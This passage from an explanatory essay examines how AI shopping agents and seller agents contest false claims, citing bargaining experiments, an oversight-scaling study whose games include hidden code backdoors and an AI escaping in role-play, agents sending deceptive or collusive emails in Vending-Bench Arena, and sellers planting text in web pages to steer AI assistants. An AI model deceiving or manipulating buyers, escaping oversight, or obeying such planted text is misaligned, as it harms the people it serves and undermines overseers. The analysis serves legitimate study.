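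Buyers can restore the balance by pooling their effort. For example, the company behind a buyer agent could test new sales pitches on behalf of all its users. Pooling raises total spending (last row of the table) because both sides have more at stake, but each buyer is $8 better off than with separate checks. As with a platform's audits, though, a pitch that gets past the shared check works on every buyer who relies on it.

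The table also assumes that the buyer agent knows the seller is lying. If only half of the sellers' claims are false and the agent can't tell which, scrutiny is worth half as much to it. In the one-buyer case with equal costs, it would then spend $4 against a liar's $8, and false claims would get through 67% of the time. Honest sellers therefore help dishonest ones by making scrutiny less worthwhile, much as they do when buyers decide how often to audit.

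The formula is a convenient assumption, and nobody has measured how the chance of fooling a buyer agent depends on what each side spends. But there is some evidence that sellers can waste money by competing to influence AI. Buecheler and colleagues cite a study in which sellers planted text in web pages to make AI search assistants promote their products and discredit competitors. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all the products less often.

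### Whether the stronger agent wins

One side may also have a better model. The best-known test of this is *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent received $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack for a week without consulting the employees.

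Anthropic ran four copies of the market, and people exchanged goods based on the deals from only one. In that copy, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are considerable given the median price of $12. Haiku sold one person's broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

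People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its results.

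Project Deal measured bargaining and did not test whether agents could detect false claims. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and had little reason to cheat each other. A shopper buying a laptop could lose money to a better negotiator even if every statement about the laptop was true.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) found that the seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Nine models negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across models selling to GPT-3.5, a weak buyer, but by only 2.6 points across models buying from it. The seller also had an advantage because only it knew the wholesale cost. Buyer agents with large budgets tended to settle too early, despite instructions to get the lowest price.

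A seller may be able to work out a shopper's budget even when the shopper never states it. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer agent shopped for headphones after reading a description of its customer, such as a graduate student or a consultant who often flies. The researchers designed each description to suggest a maximum price between $50 and $500. Another model then read the conversation and estimated that maximum. Its estimates rose by $1 for every $1 increase in the intended maximum, with an average error of $48.

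The estimates remained nearly as responsive after the researchers removed personal details from the transcripts, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still revealed information about the customer. When the agent instead had a confidential budget and no description of the customer, the estimates rose by only 21 cents for each additional dollar of budget. Shoppers who tell an agent a lot about their lives may therefore gain little protection by withholding the highest price they would pay. A seller could use the same information to choose its sales pitch as well as its price.

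A model that bargains better may not deceive better. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent wins about ten times as often as they lose. From the results, they calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability. Their calculation allows for oversight in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one.

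| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

In debate, judges did better as they became more capable, but debaters did not. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters argue against each other. In the code game, capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. But stronger attackers succeeded mainly because more of their hidden functions worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot.

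A sale in which a seller agent hides a worn battery from a lone buyer agent resembles the code game more than the debate. Adding a critic would make the sale more like a debate, but the critic would need evidence about the battery, whereas the debaters in this experiment argued over general-knowledge questions. The experiment suggests that the format of a check can matter as much as the strength of the model used. It tested models from 2025 or earlier and measured general ability using ratings by users of a chatbot website.

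There is also some evidence that stronger models don't single out weaker ones. In Vending-Bench Arena, Li and colleagues found no sign that agents sent more false, manipulative, threatening or collusive emails to less capable competitors (odds ratio 1.04, *p* = 0.91). When other models labelled the emails, the estimates ranged from 0.80 to 1.21, but with margins of error wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. None of these agents had been trained to exploit a particular opponent, but a seller could train one to exploit a popular buyer agent.

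### What could end the race

Marketing experts already expect the race to escalate. MSI, a marketing research institute, published a summary of a 2026 forum talk that advises firms to assume their competitors will also optimize for AI. The summary also recommends protecting a brand with verifiable claims. If more sellers did this, the race would become less wasteful.

Hard evidence can make persuasion useless. If a diagnostic program sends a signed battery reading and fixed code compares it with the seller's claim, better wording doesn't improve the seller's chances, so the seller has no reason to work on it. A dishonest refurbisher could still try to alter the battery's electronics so that they report a false capacity. But it would have to do this to every laptop it sells, whereas it can reuse a persuasive sentence with many buyers without extra work.

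Standard data formats help limit some kinds of persuasion. A format that requires every seller to state the return rate as a percentage would stop sellers from choosing between "9 out of 10 keep it" and "1 out of 10 returns it". A field that accepts only a number of watt-hours for battery capacity keeps out adjectives. However, a seller can put a false number in a standard field as easily as in a sentence.

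Agents' other biases also persist when they read structured data. Allouah and colleagues repeated their tests with a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page. The models still favoured certain positions and still gave badges too much or too little weight, depending on how much one thinks a badge is worth. Telling them to ignore position did not help much. Telling them to put price first as well made them pay more attention to price and less to the "Overall Pick" badge, but some preference for position remained. A shopper may therefore get better results by telling an agent what matters than by telling it what to ignore.

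Penalties work differently, because they raise the stakes for sellers that still lie. Suppose the refurbisher in the contest must pay the buyer *F* if the buyer agent exposes the false claim. Each side now has *V* + *F* at stake, so both try harder. With equal costs and one buyer, the refurbisher's average profit falls to (*V* − 3*F*)/4. If *V* is $36, lying loses money on average when *F* exceeds $12.

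If the refurbisher sends one message to five buyers who check separately, the penalty has to exceed about $82 per laptop. The $50 stake from the earlier example would deter the refurbisher in the first case but not in this one. A stake that seems large enough when a platform introduces it may become too small as sellers learn to reuse successful pitches.

Vending-Bench Arena provides a little evidence against constant escalation. The odds that an email was false, manipulative, threatening or collusive fell by about 10% with every 30 simulated days. Li and colleagues had expected the odds to rise. Bankruptcies among the worst-behaved agents can't fully explain the decline, because individual agents also became less likely to send such emails over time. But these agents did not retrain on their successes, so the simulation lacked the feature most likely to drive a race between sellers and buyer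 agents.

The argument that the race can end is strongest for claims about memory or battery capacity, where a buyer agent can combine a measurement, a fixed comparison and a stake. It is much weaker for credence claims such as "all worn parts were replaced". A buyer agent can still avoid a contest over such a claim by valuing the laptop as if the parts were old, however convincing the seller's account. The seller then gains nothing from persuasion, but an honest refurbisher also can't charge more for a new fan unless it provides evidence or backs the laptop with a guarantee.
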